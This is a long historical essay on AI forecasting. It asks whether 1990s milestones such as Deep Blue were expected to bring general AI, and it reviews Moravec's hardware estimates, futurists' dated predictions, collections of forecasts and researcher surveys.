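# What 1990s AI Milestones Were Expected to Mean for General AI, and Why Achievements Are Discounted Afterwards

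## The two questions and the background they need

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computer science concerned with making machines do things that people need intelligence to do. Since the 1950s, AI researchers and critics have judged the field's progress by achievements such as beating the world chess champion, taking dictation or driving a car in traffic. Such an achievement is a milestone when people treat it as a sign of progress towards something larger.

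Popular accounts of AI often make two claims about milestones. The first is that people in the 1990s thought that once a machine reached any of these milestones, one with general, human-like intelligence would follow within about ten years. The second is that each time a machine reached one, people decided the task had never needed intelligence.

The two claims belong together because nobody can tell whether people dismissed a milestone unfairly without knowing what they had expected of it. Someone who expected champion chess to bring all-round machine intelligence, and then saw a computer win at chess and do nothing else, would have to revise either the forecast or their view of what champion chess amounts to. So an honest forecaster should do some discounting after the fact. But this defence only works if the person held the expectation in the first place. Someone who wrote in 1990 that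 a chess computer would prove nothing about general intelligence, and repeated it in 1997 when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov, was not discounting the achievement after the fact.

Motives matter too, but they are harder to see because people with different motives may use the same words, such as "it's only calculation". One person plays down a chess victory because it exposed a mistaken belief about chess by showing that fast calculation was enough to win. Another plays it down to protect a belief about people, such as the belief that only people really think.

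### What "implied general AI" can mean

Narrow AI is a system built for one task or a small family of tasks, and Deep Blue is the standard example. General AI, also called "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) or "human-level AI", is a machine that can do most of the intellectual tasks people can do. The border is a little fuzzy, since even a narrow system may combine many skills. A self-driving car, for example, has to recognise pedestrians, predict what they will do and plan a path around them, but it can't draft a letter.

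The claim that a milestone "implied general AI within a decade" can refer to any of three different beliefs. The following invented sentences about chess illustrate them.

A dated forecast states that general AI will arrive by, or around, a given year. An example is "We will have general AI by 2005, and a computer will take the chess title somewhere along the way." This forecast fails if 2005 passes without general AI, whether or not a computer has taken the chess title.

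A conditional forecast predicts how soon general AI will follow a milestone, such as "Within ten years of a computer beating the world champion, we will have general AI." Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, and by 2007 the forecast was wrong. If no computer had beaten the champion, the forecast would have remained untested.

A sufficiency claim, such as "Only a generally intelligent machine could ever beat the world champion," contains no date. Deep Blue refuted this one the day it won. Researchers make much the same kind of claim when they call a task AI-complete, meaning that they believe it is as hard as building general AI.

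People shift between these beliefs without distinguishing them, and one person can hold several. Someone who accepted the sufficiency claim and expected a computer chess champion by 2000 was committed to expecting general AI by 2000, perhaps without noticing. But a quotation showing that someone held one of these beliefs is poor evidence that they held another. A scientist who promised general AI in twenty years may have thought chess had little to do with it, and one who thought champion chess required general intelligence may have believed both were at least a century away.

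### The AI effect and the ELIZA effect

The AI effect is the tendency to stop counting a capability as intelligence, or as AI, once machines have it. The term lumps together changes in what the capability is called, in what people think of the task, and in the test for intelligence.

Relabelling happens when people keep using a technique that works but call it search, software or statistics instead of AI. According to *Between the Booms* in Communications of the ACM, people in the 1980s called almost anything that automated a complex process with encoded rules an "expert system", a product of AI. In the 1990s, vendors sold the same basic idea as "business logic". A company that renames a technique to protect a budget is not making a judgement about intelligence.

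Losing respect for the task is a real change of opinion. A chess fan who once thought grandmasters had the finest minds may conclude, after watching a computer win, that chess takes a fairly specialised skill. The fan could be rationalising, or could have learned something about chess.

Moved criteria, or moving the goalposts, means changing the standard for success after a machine has met the original one. An example is treating chess as the test of machine intelligence, then requiring conversation instead once a machine wins at chess. This looks like the worst form of discounting, but the charge still needs evidence that somebody set the original standard and meant it.

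The opposite of the AI effect is the ELIZA effect, the tendency to credit a simple program with more understanding than it has. It is named after ELIZA, a program that Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote in 1966. ELIZA imitated a psychotherapist largely by turning the user's own statements into questions, and some users came to believe that it understood them. The ELIZA effect complicates any complaint about the AI effect, because a person who was too impressed at first ought to be less impressed later.

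### The optimism of 1956 to 1973

The field got its name from a proposal for a summer workshop held at Dartmouth College in 1956. The proposal described the main obstacle to machine intelligence as an inability to write good enough programs, more than a shortage of computing power. The roboticist Rodney Brooks points out that people adopted the phrase "artificial intelligence" quickly and without a formal definition. That left plenty of room for later arguments about what should count as AI.

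Muehlhauser (2016), who traced many of the early forecasts to their original sources, places the peak of AI hype between 1956 and 1973. Some pioneers expected general AI within a few decades. Herbert Simon's 1957 talk, best known for forecasting a computer chess champion within ten years, also predicted machines that could handle the same range of problems as the human mind. John McCarthy founded Stanford's AI project in 1963 with the aim, by one later account, of building a fully intelligent machine in a decade. Some early researchers apparently believed that the principles behind great chess were the principles behind all intelligent behaviour, so that finding them in one area would make the rest achievable. This belief, which dates from the 1950s and 1960s, is close to a sufficiency claim.

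The British mathematician I. J. Good's changing predictions are unusually easy to trace. In 1959 Good guessed that a "really useful artificial brain" would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, or between about 1972 and 1989. In 1962 Good's guess was 1978. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966), Good was vaguer, calling it "more probable than not" that the twentieth century would see an ultraintelligent machine, one far better than any person at every intellectual activity. By 1970 Good's estimate was 1994, give or take ten years, so the central date had moved back sixteen years since 1962. These machines were also more ambitious than general AI as defined above.

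Marvin Minsky of MIT was nearly as hopeful. In 1961 he thought machines might surpass people in general intelligence "within our lifetime", and in 1967 he wrote that within a generation "the problem of creating 'artificial intelligence' will be substantially solved".

The most quoted forecast of the period is also the least reliable. *Shaky, the first electronic person* (Darrach, 1970), a Life magazine article about a robot at the Stanford Research Institute, quotes Minsky as promising "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being" in three to eight years. It would read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics. According to Darrach, other researchers thought this a bit wishful and commonly estimated 15 years. Minsky denied having said it, wrote a long rebuttal at the time, and called the quotation "made up" in an interview published in 1997. There is reason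 to believe him. Muehlhauser lists several plain errors in the article, which misspells the robot's name (Shakey) and calls Alan Turing "Ronald". Bert Raphael, one of the robot's builders, complained that many of the quotations were imaginary or out of context, and that the team had never demonstrated anything for Darrach. Minsky's 1967 sentence is less exciting, but it is better evidence that he expected general AI soon because he did write it.

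In another famous line, Simon wrote in 1960 that machines would be capable, within twenty years, of doing any work a man can do. In context, this reads more like a labour economist's forecast than a promise of general AI, because the same passage lists the jobs in which people would keep their greatest comparative advantage. These include some manual work, operating earth-moving equipment, some kinds of problem solving and face-to-face service.

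Not everyone shared the optimism. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, wrote in 1963 that machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future", if they ever came. At a panel discussion in 1961, Minsky offered to bet that a computer of the day, the IBM 704, could eventually read handwriting faster than a person. John Pierce, a research director at Bell Labs, replied, "These are nice bets, but how long do we have to wait?" The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus published a long critique in 1965. Muehlhauser had expected to find it weak, but judged it largely correct about the methods of the time.

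By the early to mid-1970s, most researchers had found out how hard the problem was. McCarthy told a reporter in 1977 that the field needed "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", and estimated the wait at anywhere from five to 500 years.

### Expert systems and the AI winter

Funding returned in the 1980s for a more limited product, the expert system, which is a program that imitates a specialist's decisions by applying rules. To build one, a "knowledge engineer" interviewed the specialist, wrote down candidate rules, ran them on test cases, and went back to the specialist whenever the program got one wrong. XCON, which worked out how to assemble customers' orders for computers made by the Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), started with 480 rules. DEC said XCON and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year, according to Communications of the ACM's *How the AI Boom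 Went Bust*.

This was a boom in narrow AI. Some of its promoters made grand claims, and one project, Cyc, tried to encode enough everyday knowledge for a program to keep learning on its own from books and newspapers. But in a collection of published forecasts of human-level AI, Muehlhauser found only three from 1971 to 1992. Two came from the roboticist Hans Moravec and one from the AI scientist David Waltz. All three extrapolated from the growth of computing power, with no apparent link to expert systems. Three is an undercount, because Muehlhauser came across qualifying forecasts that the collection lacks. Still, such a small number would be surprising if promises of general AI had been common throughout the field.

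Senior researchers worried about the boom while it was going on. *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985) records a 1984 conference panel that Drew McDermott of Yale opened with a worst case. Within five years, the military's self-driving vehicles would fail to roll, every startup would go under, and nobody would be able to get money for anything connected with AI. Researchers would hurriedly rename their projects. Some people already called this the "AI Winter", after nuclear winter. On the same panel, Roger Schank, also of Yale, recalled telling a colleague ten years earlier that a set of hard problems would take about ten years. "It's been ten years. I haven't done them," Schank said, and added that fifty might not be enough.

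McDermott thought the worst case unlikely, but much of it came true. At the end of 1987 DARPA, the US military's research agency, abandoned its flagship autonomous land vehicle project. Companies that had bought expert systems, software meant to replace experts, found they had to hire new experts to maintain them. By 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff doing this work. The market for expert systems collapsed, and research grants became harder to get.

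Historians disagree about whether the slump that began in the late 1980s was the first AI winter. Some say an earlier one began around 1973, when DARPA cut its spending on AI and a critical report by James Lighthill led the British government to end support for the field at all but two universities. An article in Communications of the ACM rejects that account, describing the 1970s as a time of steady growth and the later slump as the real winter. The later slump is the one that matters for the milestones because champion chess and usable dictation arrived during it.

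### The cautious 1990s and the missing word

In the 1990s, AI had a damaged reputation, at least in Britain and the United States. Combined attendance at AI conferences fell from a peak in 1986 to a low around 1999. In *Whither AI*, Grosz (2005) recalls 1993 to 1995 as a time of "identity challenges", when expectations from the boom had gone unmet and the field needed to be realistic about what it could contribute over the coming decade. Raj Reddy, a pioneer of speech recognition, gave the keynote at the main American AI conference in 1994 and, according to the magazine report *Artificial Intelligence*, recommended pooling efforts on projects such as AI cruise control for all cars and electronic tutors. Brooks, who took over MIT's AI laboratory in 1997, complained that the field had retreated into specialised subproblems: "Nobody talks about replicating the full gamut of human intelligence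 any more."

That background counts against the claim that people in the 1990s expected general AI within ten years, but doesn't refute it. Researchers who had learned to be careful in public may have hoped for more in private, and futurists and journalists had less reason to be careful because they had no grants to protect. But the best-known promises of general AI within a decade or a generation date from between 1957 and 1970, and a later writer could easily place them thirty years too late.

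The term "artificial general intelligence" was hardly used in the 1990s. Mark Gubrud, a researcher in Maryland, used it in 1997 in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper about future arms races. He meant systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, can reason with general knowledge, and can replace people in essentially any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need human intelligence. The systems did not have to be conscious. Gubrud thought they might arrive in the first few decades of the twenty-first century.

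The word did not catch on then. Ben Goertzel writes in *Who coined the term "AGI"?* that Shane Legg suggested it independently around 2002, when Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin needed a title for a book they were editing, and that someone pointed out Gubrud's paper only some years later. When Legg suggested the term, the futurist Ray Kurzweil was using "strong AI" for roughly the same idea, with "narrow AI" as its opposite. Philosophers already used "strong AI" for something else, a thesis about whether a machine that behaves as if it has a mind really has one. So a 1990s writer discussing general AI would have called it strong AI, human-level intelligence or a truly intelligent machine, and sometimes just AI. This last usage makes it easy to mistake a forecast about narrow systems for one about general AI.

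AI is booming again. Senator, in *Implications for AI Research*, attributes the boom mostly to large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text, and to related models for tasks such as computer vision. As of December 2026, a single such model can hold a conversation, write software and prove new mathematical theorems, a range of abilities that no 1990s system came close to having.

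## What individual forecasters of the 1990s wrote about general AI

Few AI researchers of the 1990s seem to have published a date for general AI. Most of the people who did were futurists. The main exception was Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University. The published dates mostly fall between 2020 and 2040, and nearly all of the forecasters reached them by estimating the computing power of the human brain and working out when computers would match it. Moravec mentions chess, speech recognition and driving, but he didn't base his date on them.

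### Moravec's calculation

Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, starts the argument with the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because biologists understand it unusually well and robot vision programs do some of the same work. About ten times a second, the retina sends the brain about a million signals, each indicating an edge or a movement in one small patch of the image. A robot vision program needs about 100 computer instructions to detect one edge or movement. Matching the retina therefore takes 1,000,000 × 100 × 10, or a billion, instructions per second, which is 1,000 MIPS (millions of instructions per second).

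Moravec then scales this up to the whole human brain, which has a volume of about 1,500 cubic centimetres. He takes this to be 100,000 times the volume of the retina. If the rest of the brain does as much computing for its size as the retina does, the whole brain is equivalent to about 100 million MIPS. This estimate assumes efficient programs that do the same job as the brain, and a program that imitated every neuron would probably need more.

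Moravec's last step was to estimate when computers would be powerful enough. The largest supercomputers of 1998 reached a few million MIPS, and he expected their successors to have enough power within a decade. But those machines cost tens of millions of dollars, and nobody would spend that much to imitate one person when human workers were plentiful and cost far less. He therefore estimated when a computer costing about $1,000 would reach 100 million MIPS. Computers had doubled in capacity every two years after the Second World War, every 18 months in the 1980s, and about every 12 months by the late 1990s. Moravec concluded that suitable machines would appear in the 2020s and that home computers would have the necessary power before 2030.

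The doubling time makes a large difference. Moravec puts the computing power available to individual AI and robotics programs in 1998 at about 500 MIPS, which leaves a factor of 200,000 to make up, or between 17 and 18 doublings. That takes until about 2016 with one doubling a year, about 2024 with one every 18 months, and about 2033 with one every two years.

None of these steps uses a milestone, though Moravec does use Deep Blue to check his estimate of the brain's computing power. Deep Blue examined 200 million chess positions a second, and an ordinary computer needed about 16,000 instructions for each position, so when playing chess Deep Blue matched an ordinary computer running at about 3 million MIPS. That is one-thirtieth of Moravec's figure for a brain. Moravec thought Kasparov might plausibly apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of one-thirtieth, in which case his close match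 with Deep Blue supported the estimate. This is a weak check, because nobody had measured how efficiently Kasparov's brain played chess, and one-third or one three-hundredth might have sounded just as plausible.

Driving ranks much lower on the same scale. Navlab, Carnegie Mellon's self-driving vehicle, ran on about 100 MIPS, which by Moravec's conversion is roughly the mental power of a housefly. Someone who accepts that comparison has no reason to expect general AI to follow soon after a self-driving van.

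Moravec also used computing power to explain why AI had disappointed people for so long. Computers in general became about 100,000 times more powerful between 1960 and 1990, but AI researchers kept buying cheaper machines instead of faster ones, so their programs continued to run at about 1 MIPS. The power available to them started doubling every year only after 1990. In *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, an online extract from his next book, Moravec wrote that the arrival of intelligent machines "is paced by the growth of computing power".

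### How Moravec's date moved

Moravec had been making such estimates since the 1970s, when they gave much earlier dates. Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, recalls calculating in 1974 that an Apollo-scale project could match the brain in about ten years by linking a million chips, for a few billion dollars. His 1978 essay *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* argued that the gap between computers and brains, then a factor of about a million, could close in ten years, with human equivalence "perhaps by the next decade".

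A serious roboticist once published an essay forecasting general AI within about ten years. The forecast was conditional on hardware progress, with software keeping pace, and the essay appeared almost two decades before Deep Blue beat Kasparov.

There was no Apollo programme for AI, and by the end of the 1970s Moravec's estimate was 20 years, but only if people put in as much effort as the nuclear weapons laboratories did. In the mid-1980s, for the book *Mind Children* (1988), he recalculated using the retina and predicted that a $10,000 computer would have the power of a brain by about 2020 or 2030. Ten years later he thought the brain's work would take ten times as much computing as he had said in the book, and he wanted it in a $1,000 machine. His date was still about 2030, because the price of computing had been falling faster than before.

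These dates are for hardware, and a date for general AI also requires an assumption about how long the software will take. In 1988, David Waltz expected the hardware in 2017 and allowed perhaps another twenty years for the AI itself.

*The Universal Robot* (Moravec, 1991) comes closer to a dated forecast of general AI. Moravec predicted that robots with about the brainpower of a reptile would arrive between 2000 and 2010 and handle jobs such as cleaning a bathroom. The next generation, in the 2010s, would learn from success and failure like a small mammal. In the 2020s, robots would rehearse tasks in a simulated world before trying them, and might be as smart as monkeys. Between 2030 and 2040, engineers would add a reasoning program, giving a machine "most of the abilities of a human being".

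When Moravec wrote this, two computers built at Carnegie Mellon already played chess at grandmaster level, but he did not shorten the schedule because of them. He thought reasoning was the easy part, because seeing and moving had evolved over hundreds of millions of years and anything like chess over perhaps less than 100,000. He estimated that average computers were about equal to people in narrow areas such as chess, but a million times less capable in perception, movement and common sense. Without common sense, a medical program might prescribe an antibiotic for a broken bicycle.

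### Objections to the hardware argument

The journal that published the 1998 paper also published comments on it. Robin Hanson, then a health policy scholar at Berkeley, found the paper hopeful but saw a gap in the evidence. The fields where progress had followed computing power were chess, image analysis, and voice and handwriting recognition. Hanson (1998), in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, points out that many AI researchers had avoided those fields because they thought computing power was the bottleneck. They chose problems where they thought the bottleneck was knowledge, so progress in the first group is poor evidence about the second.

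If general AI mainly requires a program to know a great deal about the world, milestones such as better chess and better dictation could arrive on schedule without bringing it any closer. Douglas Lenat's team expected Cyc to need over 100 million sentences about everyday things.

Moravec agreed that intelligence needs an enormous amount of knowledge, and thought robots could acquire it in stages, much as animals had through evolution. But he still held that the timing of human-level AI depended mainly on computing power. In a toy model he sent to Hanson, 1,000 researchers with ordinary workstations reach human-level AI in year 20, when the workstations become powerful enough. If half the researchers lose their jobs and the rest get machines twice as fast, they reach it in year 19, provided that 500 people can make all the necessary discoveries. With only ten researchers, each with a supercomputer,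 the hardware is powerful enough in year 14. Moravec didn't believe that ten people could get through enough trial and error by then, so even he thought that progress could be limited by discoveries rather than hardware.

Anders Sandberg, another of the commenters, questioned whether the retina was a fair sample of the brain, because it is a flat, highly optimised structure, whereas the cortex is a dense three-dimensional network. Sandberg's rough estimate, based on the connections in the cortex, was 10 billion MIPS, a hundred times Moravec's figure. A hundredfold error would delay the forecast by only about ten years, since it adds fewer than seven doublings at 18 months each. Misjudging the brain's computing power would therefore undermine the forecast much less than being wrong about what general AI requires.

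Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, make this second point about hardware forecasts generally. They distinguish "grind", which is progress that comes from work and money, from insight, which nobody can schedule. An argument from computing trends to a date for AI works only if grind is enough, and they found that forecasters often left out that step. John McCarthy, who had been Moravec's adviser, held nearly the opposite view, that existing computers were already powerful enough and the field needed theoretical breakthroughs. If McCarthy was right, trends in computer prices could not be used to predict a date.

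### The futurists' dates

Other forecasters of the decade relied on the same trends. AI Impacts' *List of Analyses of Time to Human-Level AI*, which collects forecasts with substantial reasoning, has four from the 1990s, by the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge, Dani Eder, Eliezer Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The table lists them alongside Moravec's and Ray Kurzweil's.

| Forecaster | Written | What would arrive | When | Main basis |
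|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec | 1991 | Robots with most human abilities | 2030–2040 | Computing power, with robots developing in stages |
| Vinge | 1993 | Superhuman intelligence | Before 2023 | Computing power |
| Eder | 1993 | A singularity | 2035 | Computing power and the growth of the human population |
| Yudkowsky | 1996 | A singularity | 2021 | Computing power, with computers helping to improve computers |
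| Bostrom | 1997 | Superintelligence | By about 2033 | Estimates of the brain's power and computing trends |
| Moravec | 1998 | Affordable hardware equal to a brain | 2020s | The retina calculation |
| Kurzweil | 1999 | A computer that passes the Turing test | 2029 | Exponential trends in computing |

In this literature, a singularity is a point after which technology advances too fast for people to follow or foresee, usually because machines have taken over improving machines. Superintelligence means AI well beyond human ability. Both go beyond general AI, so someone who expected a singularity in 2021 presumably expected general AI by then. The Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation alone, is also a milestone, though a much broader one than chess.

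These are all forecasts of when AI would arrive, apart from Moravec's date for hardware. The forecasters weren't equally confident. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) outlines a case for believing that superhuman AI would come in the first third of the 21st century. In 2008 Bostrom added that he did not put the probability above one half.

The years 2021 and 2023 passed without a singularity or a superhuman machine of the kind Yudkowsky and Vinge had in mind. The later dates look much more reasonable in December 2026, given what a single AI model can now do, than they would have in 2000. None of these forecasters expected general AI by 2007, ten years after Deep Blue's victory, except possibly Vinge, whose "less than thirty years" doesn't rule it out.

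Kurzweil is the only one of them for whom anybody has scored a long list of forecasts. His 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* described life in 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, broke the forecasts for 2009 into 172 separate statements and asked nine volunteers to judge them. Each volunteer worked through the statements in random order and counted one as true if it had come true by 2011. They made 531 judgements:

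| Verdict | Judgements | Share |
|---|---|---|
| True | 146 | 27% |
| Weakly true | 82 | 15% |
| Weakly false | 73 | 14% |
| False | 172 | 32% |
| Could not classify | 58 | 11% |

Kurzweil expected portable computers to become lighter and thinner, and they did. He also expected people to wear networks of small computers in their jewellery and to talk to their machines, but they carried phones and kept typing. Quite a few of his wrong predictions involved speech recognition, even though he had worked on it himself.

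Armstrong and colleagues call 42% true or weakly true an impressive score because many of the statements were specific. This judgement is subjective, since it's hard to tell afterwards how surprising a forecast was in 1999. They were less impressed by Kurzweil's assessments of his own record, which counted 102 of 108 forecasts as correct in one version and 127 of 147 in another. Kurzweil can't learn much from his mistakes if he marks himself that generously. The 42% score shows that he could follow trends in consumer technology for ten years, but it is weak evidence for his 2029 forecast, because predicting a machine that converses like a person is a different problem.

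### The doubters

According to Moravec, many experienced AI researchers scoffed at the idea of fully intelligent machines within a few decades and thought a few centuries more believable. Moravec was arguing against them and may have exaggerated, but other evidence from the time supports his account.

Pattie Maes of MIT's Media Lab worked on software agents, programs that carry out tasks for their users. In a 1995 Wired interview, kept in Elon University's database of old predictions, she criticised the overconfidence of early AI. She said "we may never achieve" the goal of agents that are very intelligent, have common sense and understand why people do things. Her own group had "a less ambitious target", which was to build programs that noticed a user's habits and offered to take over the repetitive parts. Maes was content with the same retreat into smaller problems that Rodney Brooks complained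 about.

In 1997, the year of Deep Blue's victory, Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, discussed timing by quoting a range so wide that it hardly counts as a forecast. In an interview for *HAL's Legacy*, a book published that year about the computer in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, he recalled agreeing with McCarthy's remark that hard work would produce an intelligent system in "from four to four hundred years". Minsky was describing his views of around 1970, but Muehlhauser could trace Minsky's use of the line back only to 1981.

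### The nearest cases to the popular claim

In these forecasts, no one predicted that champion chess, dictation or driving would bring general AI within ten years, or claimed that success at those tasks would be sufficient for it. A few passages come close enough to these claims that a reader might remember them that way.

The closest example for chess is by Dan Clemmensen, a systems architect who also commented on Moravec's paper. Deep Blue used 256 special-purpose chips to evaluate positions. Clemmensen guessed that a $20 reprogrammable chip could replace each one, so an engineer could give a high-end desktop computer Deep Blue's power for any task for less than $6,000. If so, he concluded, the hardware for human-level AI already existed, and the AI was "'merely' a small matter of programming".

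Clemmensen's comment connects Deep Blue with general AI only through its hardware, which he treats as already sufficient. He doesn't suggest that winning at chess shows any progress on the programming, and the quotation marks around "merely" suggest that he knew how much was left to do. He gives no date. Deep Blue's 3 million MIPS was also only one-thirtieth of what Moravec thought a brain required. Since this was a reader's comment on somebody else's paper, it's hardly a typical forecast of the time.

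For speech and driving, the nearest case is a passage in which Moravec celebrates the progress of the 1990s. Machines were reading text and recognising speech, and robots were driving across the country. "And it is still only spring," he wrote. "Wait until summer." He uses these milestones to show what happens when AI programs finally get more computing power. The same paper puts the hardware for a humanlike machine about 30 years away, so the quotation alone makes a much bigger advance sound closer than the paper as a whole suggests.

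Moravec, the most prominent optimist among AI researchers, also estimated roughly how long it would take to get from champion chess to general AI. Writing just after Deep Blue won, he compared computing power to a flood rising over a landscape of human abilities, with arithmetic in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving in the foothills, and moving around, hand-eye coordination and dealing with other people at the peaks. By 1998 the water had reached the foothills, and Moravec expected it to cover the peaks "within another half century".

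Ten-year forecasts appear before and after the 1990s. Besides Moravec's from 1978, AI Impacts lists one from 2007 by Peter Voss, who expected human-level AI in less than ten years and probably less than five. He reasoned that other researchers were taking unnecessarily difficult routes and that shortcuts probably existed.

Moravec also tried to explain discounting. He pointed out that people once called machines that did arithmetic "giant brains", and that this feeling had become hard to recapture. Computers had turned out to be stupid at everything else, and people do long sums in such small, visible steps that the work looks mechanical. He expected engineers to be the last to admit that a robot had a mind, because they would know best how it worked. He was more willing than Deep Blue's builders to see a "paper-thin slice of mentality" in its play, but his date for general AI did not depend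 on it.

### What the collections of forecasts show

Well-known texts might not be representative, so researchers have tried to gather the rest. Armstrong and Sotala used a database of 257 predictions about AI since 1950, which Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter had assembled for the Singularity Institute, a non-profit concerned with advanced AI. Of the predictions, 95 gave some indication of when human-level AI would arrive.

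The 95 predictions came in many forms, so Armstrong reduced each to a single year. He took the midpoint of a range, the year to which a forecaster gave a 50% chance, or the median answer from a group of experts. If a forecaster predicted only a partial AI or a superintelligence, Armstrong left the date unadjusted. Phrases such as "within thirty years" required judgement, because they could mean a range or a deadline. Vinge's "less than thirty years", for example, would become 2008 if read as a range and 2023 if read as a deadline.

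Forecasters most often expected AI to arrive 16 to 25 years after their prediction. Of the 62 expert forecasts, 21 (34%) fell in that range, as did 13 of the 33 non-expert forecasts (39%). The spread within each group was also similar, with a standard deviation of 26 years for experts and 27 for non-experts, excluding dates after 2100. The 15 forecasts whose dates had already passed without AI showed a similar pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts had no visible advantage in predicting dates.

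They also tested the Maes–Garreau law, a joke named partly after the same Pattie Maes, which says that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death. The law failed the test, as only 12 of 55 forecasts fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

The finding about experts is weaker than it sounds. Two groups can give similar dates for different reasons, and one may still turn out to be more accurate, as Armstrong and Sotala acknowledge. Their "experts" also included people from software development, so the comparison doesn't cleanly separate AI researchers from everyone else. The failed forecasts are few and skewed toward early dates, since only forecasts that named a year before 2012 could have failed by then. The data do support the conclusion that forecasters of all kinds habitually chose dates 16 to 25 years away, and that a forecaster's expertise was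 no reason to trust such a date.

A more basic problem is that a collection like this doesn't represent all views equally. A reader commenting on Armstrong's 2012 blog post about the data, *AI timeline predictions*, remarked that people who expect AI soon have more reason to write about it than people who don't. People who thought AI was impossible gave no date, so the analysis left them out altogether. Maes's "may never" can't be plotted either, because it gives no year.

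Muehlhauser sorted the forecasts in a later version of the collection into four groups by source. Five were by the earliest AI scientists, 18 were by a close circle of futurists who emerged in the 1990s, 23 came from interviews that the blogger Alexander Kruel conducted in 2011 and 2012, and 29 were "other". These numbers add up to 75, but Muehlhauser gives the total as 65. The most likely explanation is that "other" should be 19. The first three groups add up to 46, which is 71% of 65, and Muehlhauser says elsewhere that they make up about 70% of the collection.

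About a quarter of the forecasts came from a small circle of people who met on the same mailing lists or kept in touch with those who did. Bostrom's *ANNOUNCEMENT* (1998) of Moravec's paper went out to one of these lists with an invitation to join the World Transhumanist Association. The people who built the collection had links to the same circle, because Yudkowsky, one of its most active members, had co-founded the institute that paid for the search. Muehlhauser suspects that searchers with friends in machine learning would have found a different set. They might also have found Ray Solomonoff's 1985 analysis, which AI Impacts lists but which isn't among the collection's three forecasts from 1971 to 1992.

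These biases have two opposite effects on the evidence for the popular claim about milestones. The searchers favoured enthusiasts, who were most likely to promise general AI within ten years. Yet the best-known futurists of the 1990s gave themselves at least twenty, which would be odd if such promises had been common among them. But the collections are likely to miss conditional forecasts, because Armstrong and Sotala analysed only predictions with dates and set conditional ones aside for later work. A 1992 forecast that general AI would follow within ten years of a computer chess champion, with no date for the champion, could easily be missing from the 95. The collections also contain little from the decade's ordinary AI researchers, most of whom would have offered a date only if asked.

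## What surveys asked researchers

Nobody seems to have surveyed AI researchers about general AI in the 1990s. Muehlhauser knew of no expert survey on its timing between 1972 and 2005, and AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Surveys* (2015), a list that has since grown to 20 surveys, has the same gap. A survey should have been a better guide to what ordinary researchers thought than published forecasts are, because it would have reached people who never volunteered a date.

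Surveys from before and after the gap give some idea of what researchers thought during it. A 1997 survey of speech researchers came surprisingly close to asking about general AI, though it didn't mention it by name.

### Before and after the gap

*Machines and the Theory of Intelligence* (Michie, 1973) reports a 1972 poll of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or close to machine intelligence. One question was how many years it would take to build a "computing system exhibiting intelligence at adult human level". Of those who answered, 27% said 20 years or less, 32% said between 20 and 50 years, and 42% said more than 50.

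Nearly three quarters of the researchers surveyed expected to wait until after 1992. Many still took the idea seriously, since about half of those who answered a question about machines eventually taking over human affairs rated the risk as more than negligible. They also sound much less hopeful than the researchers in Darrach's Life article from two years earlier, which is one more reason not to treat the article as a record of what the field believed.

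The median answer was 50 years, or 2022, but respondents may have expected general AI somewhat earlier. Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, thinks the poll offered only about five possible answers, and there seems to have been no option between 20 and 50 years. Someone who expected general AI in 35 years may well have rounded up to 50. Little else is known about the method, and AI Impacts (2015) could not tell whether Michie ran the poll himself.

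Even so, Grace points out that 50 years is longer than the median in almost all the later surveys, which was typically 30 to 40 years. By her count, 63 people answered the question, whereas the Singularity Institute's collection contains only 11 other forecasts from before 1980. If the poll and the famous quotations disagree, the quotations are more likely to be unrepresentative.

Michie's article also gives a reason for caution about milestones. He compared going to the Moon with going to the tobacconist. The Apollo guidance computer could manage the first because fairly simple equations described everything in its world. On the way to the tobacconist, the stairs might be blocked, the door locked or the weather bad, and nobody could write a routine for every case in advance. Michie listed seven abilities that a working model of an intelligent system would need, such as making its own plans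 and learning from its failures, and gave the Apollo software a significant mark for only one. He called the software a masterpiece but would not count it as AI. So 24 years before Deep Blue beat Kasparov, at least one leading researcher had given a reason not to treat a spectacular result as evidence of general intelligence.

After the gap, AI Impacts lists a 2005 survey of 26 technology experts, few of whom worked in AI. Their median date for a machine equivalent to the human brain was 2085. A year later, participants at AI@50, a conference held fifty years after the Dartmouth workshop, estimated when computers would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. The median answer was more than 50 years away.

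The typical answer was therefore about 50 years in 1972 and more than 50 in 2006. If most AI researchers of the 1990s expected general AI within ten years of a chess victory, researchers must have become far more optimistic after 1972 and then lost that optimism by 2006. This is possible, since people who had expected a lot from Deep Blue would have had nine years to lower their expectations before AI@50. But it would be surprising for optimism to rise so much in the middle of an AI winter.

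### Twelve statements about speech

In 1997 Roger Moore, a British speech researcher, helped to organise a workshop on automatic speech recognition and understanding in Santa Barbara, California. The first commercial program for dictating in continuous speech, without a pause after every word, had gone on sale that April, and Deep Blue had won its match in May. *Results from a Survey of Attendees at ASRU 1997 and 2003* (Moore, 2005) reports that attendees received a list of twelve statements and wrote down the year they expected each to come true, or an X for "never". Of the 180 attendees, 81 responded.

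Moore repeated the survey at the same series of workshops in 2003, 2009, 2015 and 2021, with 105, 127, 61 and 21 respondents. The table gives the median dates from three of the five rounds, as published in Moore and Marxer's *Progress and Prospects for Spoken Language Technology* (2023). "Never" evidently counts as later than any date, so the median is "never" when more than half the respondents gave that answer.

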